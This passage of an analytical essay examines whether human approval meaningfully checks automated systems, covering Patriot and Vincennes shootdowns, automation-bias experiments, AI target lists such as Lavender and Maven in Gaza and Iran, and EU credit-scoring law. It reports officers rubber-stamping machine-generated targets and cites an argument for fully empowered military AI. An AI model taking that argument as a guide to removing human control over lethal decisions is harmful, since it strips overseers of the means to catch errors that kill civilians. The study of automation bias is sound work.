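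On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, after the system classified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers made ready but had not yet ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as it could. If that account is right, a ban on autonomous decisions might have made a difference, because someone would have had to decide whether to fire. The officer might still have approved the launch. US Army guidance from 2002 warned that operators facing a ballistic missile have very little time to decide. Nothing on the screen would have suggested that the target was a friendly jet.

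Breaking Defense, a military news site, counts 11 Patriot launches in that war, so nearly one in five brought down an allied aircraft. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures. It found that Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures did not suit the mission, and criticised the army's preference for automatic mode. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

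### What the Vincennes crew had in front of them

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing some 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is unusually informative because the ship's computers had recorded their data on tape, so investigators could compare what many of the consoles had shown, second by second, with what the crew remembered.

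The first mistake was identifying the airliner as a possible fighter. Airliners send IFF replies in Mode III, while Mode II is military. The ship's main system received only Mode III replies from Flight 655, from take-off until the missiles hit. But the sailor in charge of identification also had a separate IFF display, and on it he saw a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. This display read replies from a distance he set by hand and did not follow an aircraft as it moved. He had left it set to the area of the airport for almost 90 seconds. Investigators thought it had probably picked up a military plane on the ground, because the weather that morning was carrying radio signals unusually far. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and a colleague added that label to the aircraft's track on the large screen the commanders were watching.

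One officer was not convinced and jumped up to tell the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, and the operation went on.

The second mistake concerned altitude. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a sailor began reporting over the internal radio circuit that it was descending, as an attacker might. His own console would have shown it climbing. The airliner was at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing when the missiles left the ship. The large screens could not display altitude, so Rogers depended on what people told him. His air warfare officer had the correct figure on a console in front of him but passed on the shouted reports without looking. The officer told the inquiry he had no reason to doubt them.

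Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly three minutes and forty seconds, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. The crew repeatedly radioed warnings, but Flight 655 never replied, probably because its pilot was busy with air traffic control and not listening to the distress frequency. Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor who reported the descent had become so sure of an attack that he unconsciously fitted the data to it. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment".

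### Did the crew reject the machine?

The inquiry does not support the claim in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian aircraft. Kahn and colleagues repeat this claim in their study of West Point cadets and add that the crew rejected the system's output, which would make the shootdown a case of algorithm aversion. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry's report that the navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis had a climbing track with a Mode III reply, which suggested an airliner but did not prove it was one, because Iranian military aircraft had used all the IFF modes and sometimes followed commercial routes.

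So Aegis never advised the crew that this was an airliner, and they had no such advice to reject. The error began when an operator trusted a reading on the separate display too much and attached it to the wrong aircraft. The reading had probably come from a real military aircraft. After that, the officers on the Vincennes listened to each other and stopped checking their consoles, much as the students in Skitka's flight simulator listened to a computer and stopped checking their gauges. Human advice can steer a commander as powerfully as a machine's, and a ban on autonomous decisions doesn't prevent that either.

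Even so, one finding in the US Department of Defense report suggests that human involvement is not always a safeguard. The investigators believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's command system. Aegis might still have fired on the airliner in automatic mode. Under the ship's procedures, an operator had already labelled the plane "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the coast. The outcome would have depended on the criteria somebody had loaded into the system, and the Patriot shootdowns show what can happen when such criteria are too broad.

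Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single piece of information would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still coming closer, had ignored every warning and had taken off from a military airfield. He put the main responsibility on Iran and concluded that nobody on the ship was culpable. The recommendations were that the navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the separate IFF display follow the aircraft the operator had selected.

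The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft but was not in the gunfight. Two of its crew recalled recognising a regular airliner and telling their superior, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship, which was an easier call because it wasn't heading towards him. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that pressure on the Vincennes did more harm than any shortage of data.

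The tapes also showed afterwards that the first account was wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had at first said the plane was diving outside its air corridor, when it was climbing inside it. Several of the crew sincerely remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The investigators found that the airliner did pass through that height, but only as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. An inquiry relying only on witnesses might well have concluded that the plane was descending before it was hit.

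### Two services with different habits

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses the two cases to argue that an organisation can bias its crews. The army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and its instructors emphasised rote drills over judgment. The navy had several sailors help identify each track on an Aegis ship, even when the computer could do this alone. A 1991 navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, so a missing reply might not indicate a hostile aircraft.

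That reading is plausible, though two accidents are too few to show which approach is safer. But they make it hard to treat training as a remedy in itself. The British board found that the Patriot crew were fully trained, and the training had taught them to trust the system. A government could follow the Geneva text's sentence on automation bias by training every operator, and make matters worse if the course taught them to act fast and trust the machine.

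### Nine thousand people and a random adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe an experiment based on the same sort of problem. In 2022 they surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Each person had to say whether a pictured military aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

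Participants began with five untimed practice rounds, with feedback after each answer. They averaged 2.65 correct answers, only slightly better than guessing. They then completed ten real rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden, with ten seconds to identify it in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones. After answering, they received advice from a team member, either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still being tested and trained. They could then keep or change their answer. In about one in nine rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

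Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have agreed with a person's first answer about half the time, giving them no reason to change. If nearly all the changes came in the other half, participants switched in almost half of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

Describing an adviser as well tested made people slightly more willing to follow it, by less than two percentage points when the adviser was an AI. People were most willing to follow a human described as well tested, but they preferred the AI when testing was described as incomplete. People who had done well in practice switched their answers less often. With AI advice, those with a perfect practice score switched in 18% of rounds, compared with over 25% for those with no correct practice answers.

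The chance of switching after AI advice also varied with people's background in AI. It was 20% for those with the least, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most.

These percentages don't show whether people were right to switch. Changing a wrong answer on good advice is a sensible use of the adviser, and it was reasonable to want help in the hardest rounds, where one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden. An appendix gives accuracy results for people who had done badly in practice. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches after AI advice corrected a mistake and the rest created one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% were corrections.

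### Cadets against civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to their 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with the civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The second study measures accuracy directly, using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the answer against a guide.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
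|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the paper's tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer, according to its text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
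| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper does not explain why its two sets of switching rates use different bases, but in both, cadets switched about 60% as often as civilians. The clearest result is the estimate that, when the AI was wrong, cadets took its advice in about one round in twelve and civilians in nearly one in five. The real gap may be larger, because cadets probably started with the right answer more often and so had more chances to be talked out of it.

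The figure in the last row appears to include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change, although the researchers call it algorithm aversion and report that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so 45% of all rounds is roughly nine-tenths of the rounds in which it was right. Even very stubborn people would hardly reach that figure unless many of them had agreed with the AI from the start. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

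Both experiments have a deeper problem as tests of how well people calibrate their trust. The yes-or-no advice was right half the time, no better than a coin toss, so the best strategy was to ignore it. Participants did not know this, but those who could do better than guess were not showing algorithm aversion when they rejected the advice, because it was less reliable than they were. The experiments are a good measure of how easily advice moves people.

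The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when it did not, whereas the description made little difference to the young civilians. The label was worthless in this task because advisers described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others. With a real weapon, test results should indicate how reliable the system is, so it is sensible for an officer to ask for them. The Patriot crew might have benefited from knowing how often their system mistook aircraft for missiles.

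### Was it the training?

The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more careful, and some facts fit this. West Point teaches all its students about working with machines, and the cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did. More cadets also disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly leaned toward agreeing.

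The paper's statistics only partly support this explanation. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI, being at West Point still predicted fewer errors. But neither background in AI nor attitude to it predicted errors on its own. If lessons about AI explained the difference, one would expect people who knew more about AI to make fewer errors, whichever group they were in. Perhaps other parts of military training matter more, such as practice at deciding under pressure, or perhaps West Point admits people who are already careful. Testing the same cadets before and after their training could help separate these explanations.

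The comparison has other weaknesses. The course director emailed 529 cadets, offering a very small amount of course credit, and fewer than half completed the survey. Those who volunteered may be the students who take the pictures seriously. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets came from a single American academy and answered three years later. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, which is fair. They add that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, which is harder to accept, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and many people have since seen a chatbot state something false with complete confidence.

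An earlier experiment found much stronger effects. Colin Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), asked people to imagine controlling an armed drone. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

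The results probably differ because Holbrook's participants could no longer see the image and had only a fading memory to check the robot's opinion against. In the easier aircraft rounds, a person who had looked carefully had good grounds for their first answer. The Patriot crew were closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, since they had a symbol on a screen and no independent view of the sky. On the Vincennes, the evidence was available on the consoles, but hardly anyone had the time or inclination to look at it.

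### How far this reaches into combat

The aircraft experiments gave human judgment a better chance than most military systems do, because participants had to make their own identification before they received the advice. A Patriot operator sees the computer's classification first and may never form a separate opinion. This difference may partly explain why even the civilians resisted most of the wrong advice. A possible remedy, which a designer could test cheaply, is to hide the machine's classification until the operator has entered their own. That would take time, and a crew with one minute may not have any to spare.

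In other respects, the experiments leave out what made the real cases hard. The participants were not under fire, and their mistakes killed no one. Stress might make people rely too heavily on the machine or stop reading its output altogether, and the two shootdowns include examples of both. The design also could not detect omission errors. The adviser in the aircraft task gave only a one-line verdict, whereas a language model can also argue for its answer.

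Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They want it repeated with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers, who may have developed different habits than the cadets. They also propose laboratory experiments with teams, to test what happens when standing procedures call for more trust in a system than it deserves. Teams also matter because each participant in the surveys and in Holbrook's experiments dealt with one adviser, while Rogers was listening to an officer who was listening to a sailor who had misread a console. None of the experiments so far has tested a chain like that.

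## AI-generated target lists approved by humans in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran both used software to find targets faster than human analysts could. Both militaries say that humans approved the strikes. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied to either campaign, because the definition agreed in Geneva excludes systems that cannot attack until a person orders it. These two wars are the closest thing to a real test of how much human approval matters when software helps write the target list.

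### From sensor data to a strike

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps armies follow from finding a target to striking it. US Army doctrine divides it into deciding, detecting, delivering and assessing, and leaves final approval to commanders, as Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau explains in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026).

Many American targets begin as entries in a database. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps one with thousands of possible enemy sites, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Officers nominate targets, legal advisers review them, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves them. Reviewers recheck fixed targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti's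 *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). If something looks odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images.

Software can narrow what people see at every one of these steps.

| Step | What people do | How software can narrow their view |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Analysts gather images, intercepted messages and reports. | Filters pick out the small share that anyone will read. |
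| Listing | Analysts enter a site or a person in a database. | The entry reduces the evidence to a label such as "naval base", and doubts may sit in another system. |
| Ranking | Planners choose which entries to nominate. | Low-ranked entries get little attention, and high-ranked ones arrive looking important. |
| Legal review | Lawyers check the target's status and the likely harm to civilians. | The lawyer may see a summary and an estimate without the evidence behind them. |
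| Approval | A commander accepts or rejects the target. | The commander may see a few lines on each target, or many targets at once. |
| Assessment | Analysts judge what the strike hit. | Reports pass through the same databases, which can hide the original mistake. |

In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University, a Pentagon college, centre their argument on this narrowing. They argue that ranking and framing constrain people's judgment before any formal decision. They also worry that when news of a strike's effects comes through the data systems that informed the decision, commanders may infer that the strike worked without ever observing the result.

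Human staff also limit what a commander sees, since nobody can look at every photograph of a country. But a commander can ask an analyst why a site is on the list and get an answer, while there may be nobody to ask about an AI-generated score.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The journalist Yuval Abraham published the best-known account of such a list in April 2024 in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Its sources were unnamed intelligence officers.

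Lavender looked for certain characteristics and scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many they had. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list reached as many as 37,000 names at one point, according to a summary in Fortune (2024). The dataset behind the scores included some civil defence workers, which may have led the software to treat similar people as militants. The officers said that Israeli intelligence knew the system was right only about 90% of the time. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants.

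Early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. It did not require them to find out why the system had listed someone or to examine the raw intelligence, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man. At that rate, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

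That check could catch only one kind of mistake, a woman whom the software had taken for a fighter. A male civil defence worker misidentified in the same way would pass. Even a rested and sceptical officer who did exactly what the army asked would have approved nearly all the wrong names, so the instructions were as much at fault as the officers' inattention.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings, rather than people, as targets. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that the system generated targets "almost automatically" and that a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". A third system, Where's Daddy?, monitored the people on Lavender's list and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. Even when Lavender was right about a man, these alerts steered the officer towards a time when the man's children were likely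 to be in the building.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told reporters that the data was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It also denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Nover writes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed.

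These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because "advisory" describes the software's formal role, while the officers were describing how they used it. The military has not published its approval records, which would show how long people looked at each target and how often they rejected one. Fortune could not verify what the officers said.

### The limits that commanders set

Even with a perfect target list, commanders would decide how many bystanders an army may kill to reach each militant. Abraham's report had already blamed a "permissive policy for casualties" alongside the lack of oversight.

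Later reporting put more emphasis on that policy. In December 2024 a New York Times investigation described an order that Israeli commanders issued within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The order let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of ordinary fighters and minor military sites, and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could sometimes risk killing five civilians, and rarely ten or more.

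Suppose Lavender had never made a mistake, and officers approved strikes on 1,000 fighters in their homes. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would have allowed up to 5,000 deaths, and a limit of 20 would have allowed up to 20,000, though real strikes often kill fewer than the limit. Humans chose the higher limit, which quadrupled the maximum. By comparison, a 10% error rate would mean that 100 of the 1,000 men were the wrong targets.

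The software still mattered, because an army that can find only a few dozen junior fighters gains little from permission to bomb them. One officer said that with Lavender, "the targets never end". According to the same New York Times investigation, officers also used a crude model, based mainly on phone use in the wider neighbourhood, to estimate how many civilians were in a building. An officer whose estimate was within the limit could still exceed it if the model had undercounted a family.

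### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a briefing transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). They had hit 5,500 by 11 March. By the ceasefire in April, the total was more than 13,000, PBS News reported, citing Caine. The Pentagon says the campaign lasted less than 40 days, which means American forces hit an average of at least 325 targets a day.

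The main software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines surveillance, logistics and intelligence data on one display. People familiar with the system told The Washington Post that while officers were planning the campaign, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said it also helped choose the weapons. An officer can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

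Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents for the system. According to The New York Times (2026), it helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

Nobody has said publicly how many of the 13,000 targets Maven proposed. The United States had been drawing up target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and officers added hundreds more sites in the weeks before it began. Albergotti's sources say the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites already on a list. The total counts strikes regardless of how their targets were chosen, so it is weak evidence of how many targets an AI picked.

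Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, the headquarters running the war. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", he said in an 11 March video quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He added that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. In April he told reporters that humans were "always in the loop", according to Iran Watch's transcript of the briefing. Cooper did not say how long the humans looked at proposed targets, what information they saw, or how many targets they rejected.

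### The school in Minab

On the first morning, about an hour after the bombing began, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Zachary Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

The school building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. A fence went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that the watchtowers were later removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was marked out and the walls were painted blue and pink. An image from 1 December 2025, published by Amnesty International (2026), shows people standing in front of the school.

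The DIA's data still labelled it a military target. Officers at Central Command used that data to draw up the coordinates for the strike, people briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times in March. The paper compared the mistake to one in 1999, when the CIA used old maps and NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The planners had assumed that the agency had verified the site. That error happened without AI because each officer trusted the one before, much as the crew of the Vincennes had.

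More details came out in July. An analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, according to press reports that 25 U.S. senators cited in a letter to the Pentagon. But the analyst entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. In a separate letter, Senator Tim Kaine complained that officials had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

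Cohen's sources added that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. They did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the warnings were alerts inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

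If this is right, the humans were not deferring to a machine at the last stage, because they declined to check again when the software prompted them to. But the software had steered them earlier by showing a school as a naval building. The alert could have led them to correct that label, but it could not delay the strike. It may also have appeared on so many old entries that commanders stopped treating it as information about any particular one.

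An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report on the strike in April, but the Pentagon still had not released it in July. The Pentagon also had not ordered the full intelligence review that analysts almost always do after a strike of this kind. One American official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted the blame.

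AI's role in the error remains unknown. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. But they spoke anonymously, and the investigation was unfinished. Their accounts don't show whether Maven proposed the school or moved it up the list, or whether Claude summarised a file on it. They also don't show who approved the target, how long that person looked at it, or whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of the satellite images. Maven may have just copied the DIA's label. In that case AI did not cause the mistake, though a high ranking might have made the label look more credible.

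AI might also have prevented it. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have found the school, and that Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that software will compare target databases with public maps and flag anything odd for a human to review. Such software would also steer people, but in a direction that most critics of military AI would welcome. It would have helped in Minab only if commanders had heeded its warnings more than they heeded the alerts they already had.

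### How long can anyone look at each target?

The argument that volume ruins human review depends on arithmetic, which is simple enough to write down:

minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each works in a day) ÷ (targets a day × checks per target)

The US military has not published the number of reviewers, so suppose there are 50, each spending ten hours a day checking targets, and that every target gets one check. Together they have 30,000 minutes a day. Suppose also that one commander spends ten hours, or 600 minutes, a day approving targets. The first three rows below use the pace of the war with Iran, and the last assumes software that proposes five times as many targets as American forces struck on the first day.

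| Targets a day | Each target's share of 50 reviewers | Each target's share of one commander |
|---|---|---|
| 325 (average for the campaign) | 92 minutes | 1 minute 51 seconds |
| 458 (average up to 11 March) | 66 minutes | 1 minute 19 seconds |
| 1,000 (first day) | 30 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 5,000 (imagined) | 6 minutes | 7 seconds |

The reviewers have more time to check targets than the critics' argument suggests. Half an hour is enough to look at a recent photograph and search a map. If an image analyst, a lawyer and a weapons specialist must each check every target, each has ten minutes, which is tight but still thirty times as long as the officer in Gaza described. The military can also add reviewers as the list grows, and The Washington Post reports that it sent in extra analysts during the war.

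An army cannot add senior commanders in the same way. On the first day, a single commander would have had 36 seconds per target, close to the 20 seconds that made Lavender notorious. Several commanders may have shared the work, or approved targets in groups, but grouping adds no time per target. A commander who approves 25 targets in 15 minutes still has 36 seconds for each. A senior commander's approval can then mean little more than confirming that the staff followed the procedure.

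The table overstates the time pressure in one respect. Caine said the opening strikes had taken months, and in some cases years, to plan. If the same 50 people had spent the previous 30 days on the first 1,000 targets, they would have had 15 hours for each. The missile hit the school on the first morning, and the analyst's note about it had been in the wrong system since 2019. Speed therefore explains Minab less well than it explains Gaza. It may still have contributed, because Cohen's sources describe a rush, and three people told The Washington Post that the scale of the operation may have kept older targets from being rechecked.

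More time also helps little if reviewers have nothing to check the list against. They could study an entry marked "naval base" for an hour without learning whether the label is correct. Checking a current satellite image for five minutes might have saved the school.

### Machine control or human policy?

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras of the US Army War College called human control an illusion in a War Room article. They predict that in a future high-intensity war, when recommendations arrive faster than anyone can deal with them, overloaded officers will bundle decisions, defer to the machine and change the system's settings without permission. An officer might ask for shorter summaries or let the AI handle more cases alone. Each change eases the backlog but leaves the officer knowing less. Hill and Gerras argue that bundling turns a human "in the loop" into a human "on the loop", even if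 the army keeps using the first term.

This doesn't lead them to favour a ban. They think fully empowered military AI is probably inevitable, and that a machine designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a hurried human with a decision aid. So the claim that human approval is hollow can support removing the human as easily as restricting the machine. But their evidence for that claim is thin. They rely on psychology and on statements by Lavender's users, including one who claimed "zero added value as a human", and have no measurements of officers at work.

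Annett and Giordano describe a slower change, in which users come to give a system's reasoning as much weight as their own, or more, because it has a good record. Meanwhile, responsibility spreads across designers, commanders and operators, making it harder to say who decided on a strike. They propose continually checking the system against events on the ground, but concede that this takes up some of the time the software saves.

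Fecteau takes the opposite view of the war with Iran, arguing that analysts verified the intelligence, lawyers reviewed it, commanders decided, and all of them remained responsible. Fecteau thinks flawed intelligence and the fog of war were the likely cause of the strike on the school at Minab. This account accurately describes what doctrine requires, but not necessarily what happened. If people did carry out all those steps for the school, the steps did not prevent the strike. Fecteau also shares some of the critics' fear, warning that officers may increasingly "validate model logic" when they should challenge it.

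On the public evidence, human policy explains Minab better than machine control does. People neglected the database, and commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts. Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that Hegseth had also sharply cut back the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of armed conflict already requires.

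Lavender is the stronger case for the critics, because its users said they were a rubber stamp. But if their account is right, that was also the result of a policy the army could have changed, since it told officers they could adopt the list without checking the basis for it. A different kind of rule might have helped in Minab. The Pentagon could, for instance, have required someone to compare every fixed target with a recent image before a strike, and blocked approval until they had. At ten minutes per target, 50 reviewers would have checked the first day's 1,000 targets in three hours and twenty minutes.

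## Europe's rule against fully automated credit decisions

Banking already has a rule close to the ban that campaigners want for weapons. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has restricted fully automated decisions about people. Judges have since ruled on cases in which a bank formally made the decision but a computer's score almost entirely determined it. Article 22 is therefore a better test of the critics' objection that machines steer the humans who decide than a draft treaty that no court has applied.

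### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), so a company that makes such decisions without a legal ground breaks the law even if no customer objects.

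The ban has three exceptions. A machine may decide when the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the customer has explicitly consented. In each case the customer can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

The woman who wants €8,000 for a car may therefore still receive a refusal that no person has looked at. If she knows her rights, she can insist on a human review. The reviewer will know that the software has already rejected the application, and may start from that decision. But the applicant can bring new evidence, such as a payslip the software never had or proof that an old debt belonged to someone else. The students in Skitka's flight simulator followed the computer mainly because they had stopped looking at the gauges, whereas an applicant who complains gives the contrary evidence directly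 to the reviewer.

### When a human's involvement counts

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software produces. If the employee routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as "solely" automated. For the review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

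This is more than the Geneva text requires of an officer who approves a strike. Pakistan's delegate there distinguished between having the capacity to change the outcome and taking care over it, and the reviewer must meet both conditions. A loan officer who may overrule the software but has forty files to clear before lunch meets the first and probably fails the second.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the required level of human involvement remains unclear, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a human really made a decision. A refused applicant sees a signed letter, but not how long the officer looked at her file or how often that officer disagrees with the software.

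### A score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells banks, phone companies and landlords a score that estimates how likely someone is to pay. SCHUFA assumes that people will behave like others with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. The company told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

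OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018 and lost. She then sued the authority in Wiesbaden, and the court there asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that it could, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with the person.

The Court considered three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly, to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. For the second condition, it looked at SCHUFA's computerized production of the score rather than at how the bank had handled the application. For the third, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumer loans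 "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient.

The second step stops a bank from avoiding the rule just by having a person sign off at the end. If the Court had counted only the bank's refusal as the decision, someone would have had to establish whether the loan officer had really thought about it. Because the Court treated the decision as made when SCHUFA produced the score, the officer's state of mind matters much less.

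The Court also had a practical concern that companies could get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them. If only the bank's act counted as a decision, people might get no explanation from either company. SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to do so, because it had decided nothing, while the bank might have the duty but could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

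In effect, the judges accepted the critics' third premise, that a heavily steered decision is no real check, and attached a legal consequence to it. This partly answers the critics' fourth premise, that no practical rule can help. Under the definition agreed in Geneva, the inquiry ends with the officer who orders the strike. Under a treaty that borrowed the Court's approach, it would also matter how heavily the officer relied on the target list. Lavender's users, by their own account, relied on it for nearly everything.

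The answer is only partial because the judgment regulates the steering of loan officers but does not reduce it. Changing a score's legal status does not make them examine files more closely. The ruling also concerned a case with three parties: an agency, a bank and an applicant. Many banks calculate their own scores. The same reasoning would seem to apply when a loan officer follows a score produced by another department's software in the same bank, but the Court did not have to decide that. Its conclusion also depended on a finding about how German banks behave. Experiments are needed to establish how closely lenders follow such scores, and the judgment cites none.

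### How strong is "strongly", and who proves it?

Within days of the judgment, Hoffmann (2023) pointed out in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that it left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could show this. German courts then gave very different answers. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reviews most of the rulings below. The Nuremberg-Fürth ruling comes from LG Nürnberg-Fürth's *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025).

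| Court | What was enough to show that the score was decisive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, May 2024 | An abstract risk that it would be | Banned the automated calculation and forwarding of scores |
| Nuremberg-Fürth, January 2025 | Proof that the recipient relied solely or decisively on it, without using other information | Simply producing and passing on a score is not an automated decision |
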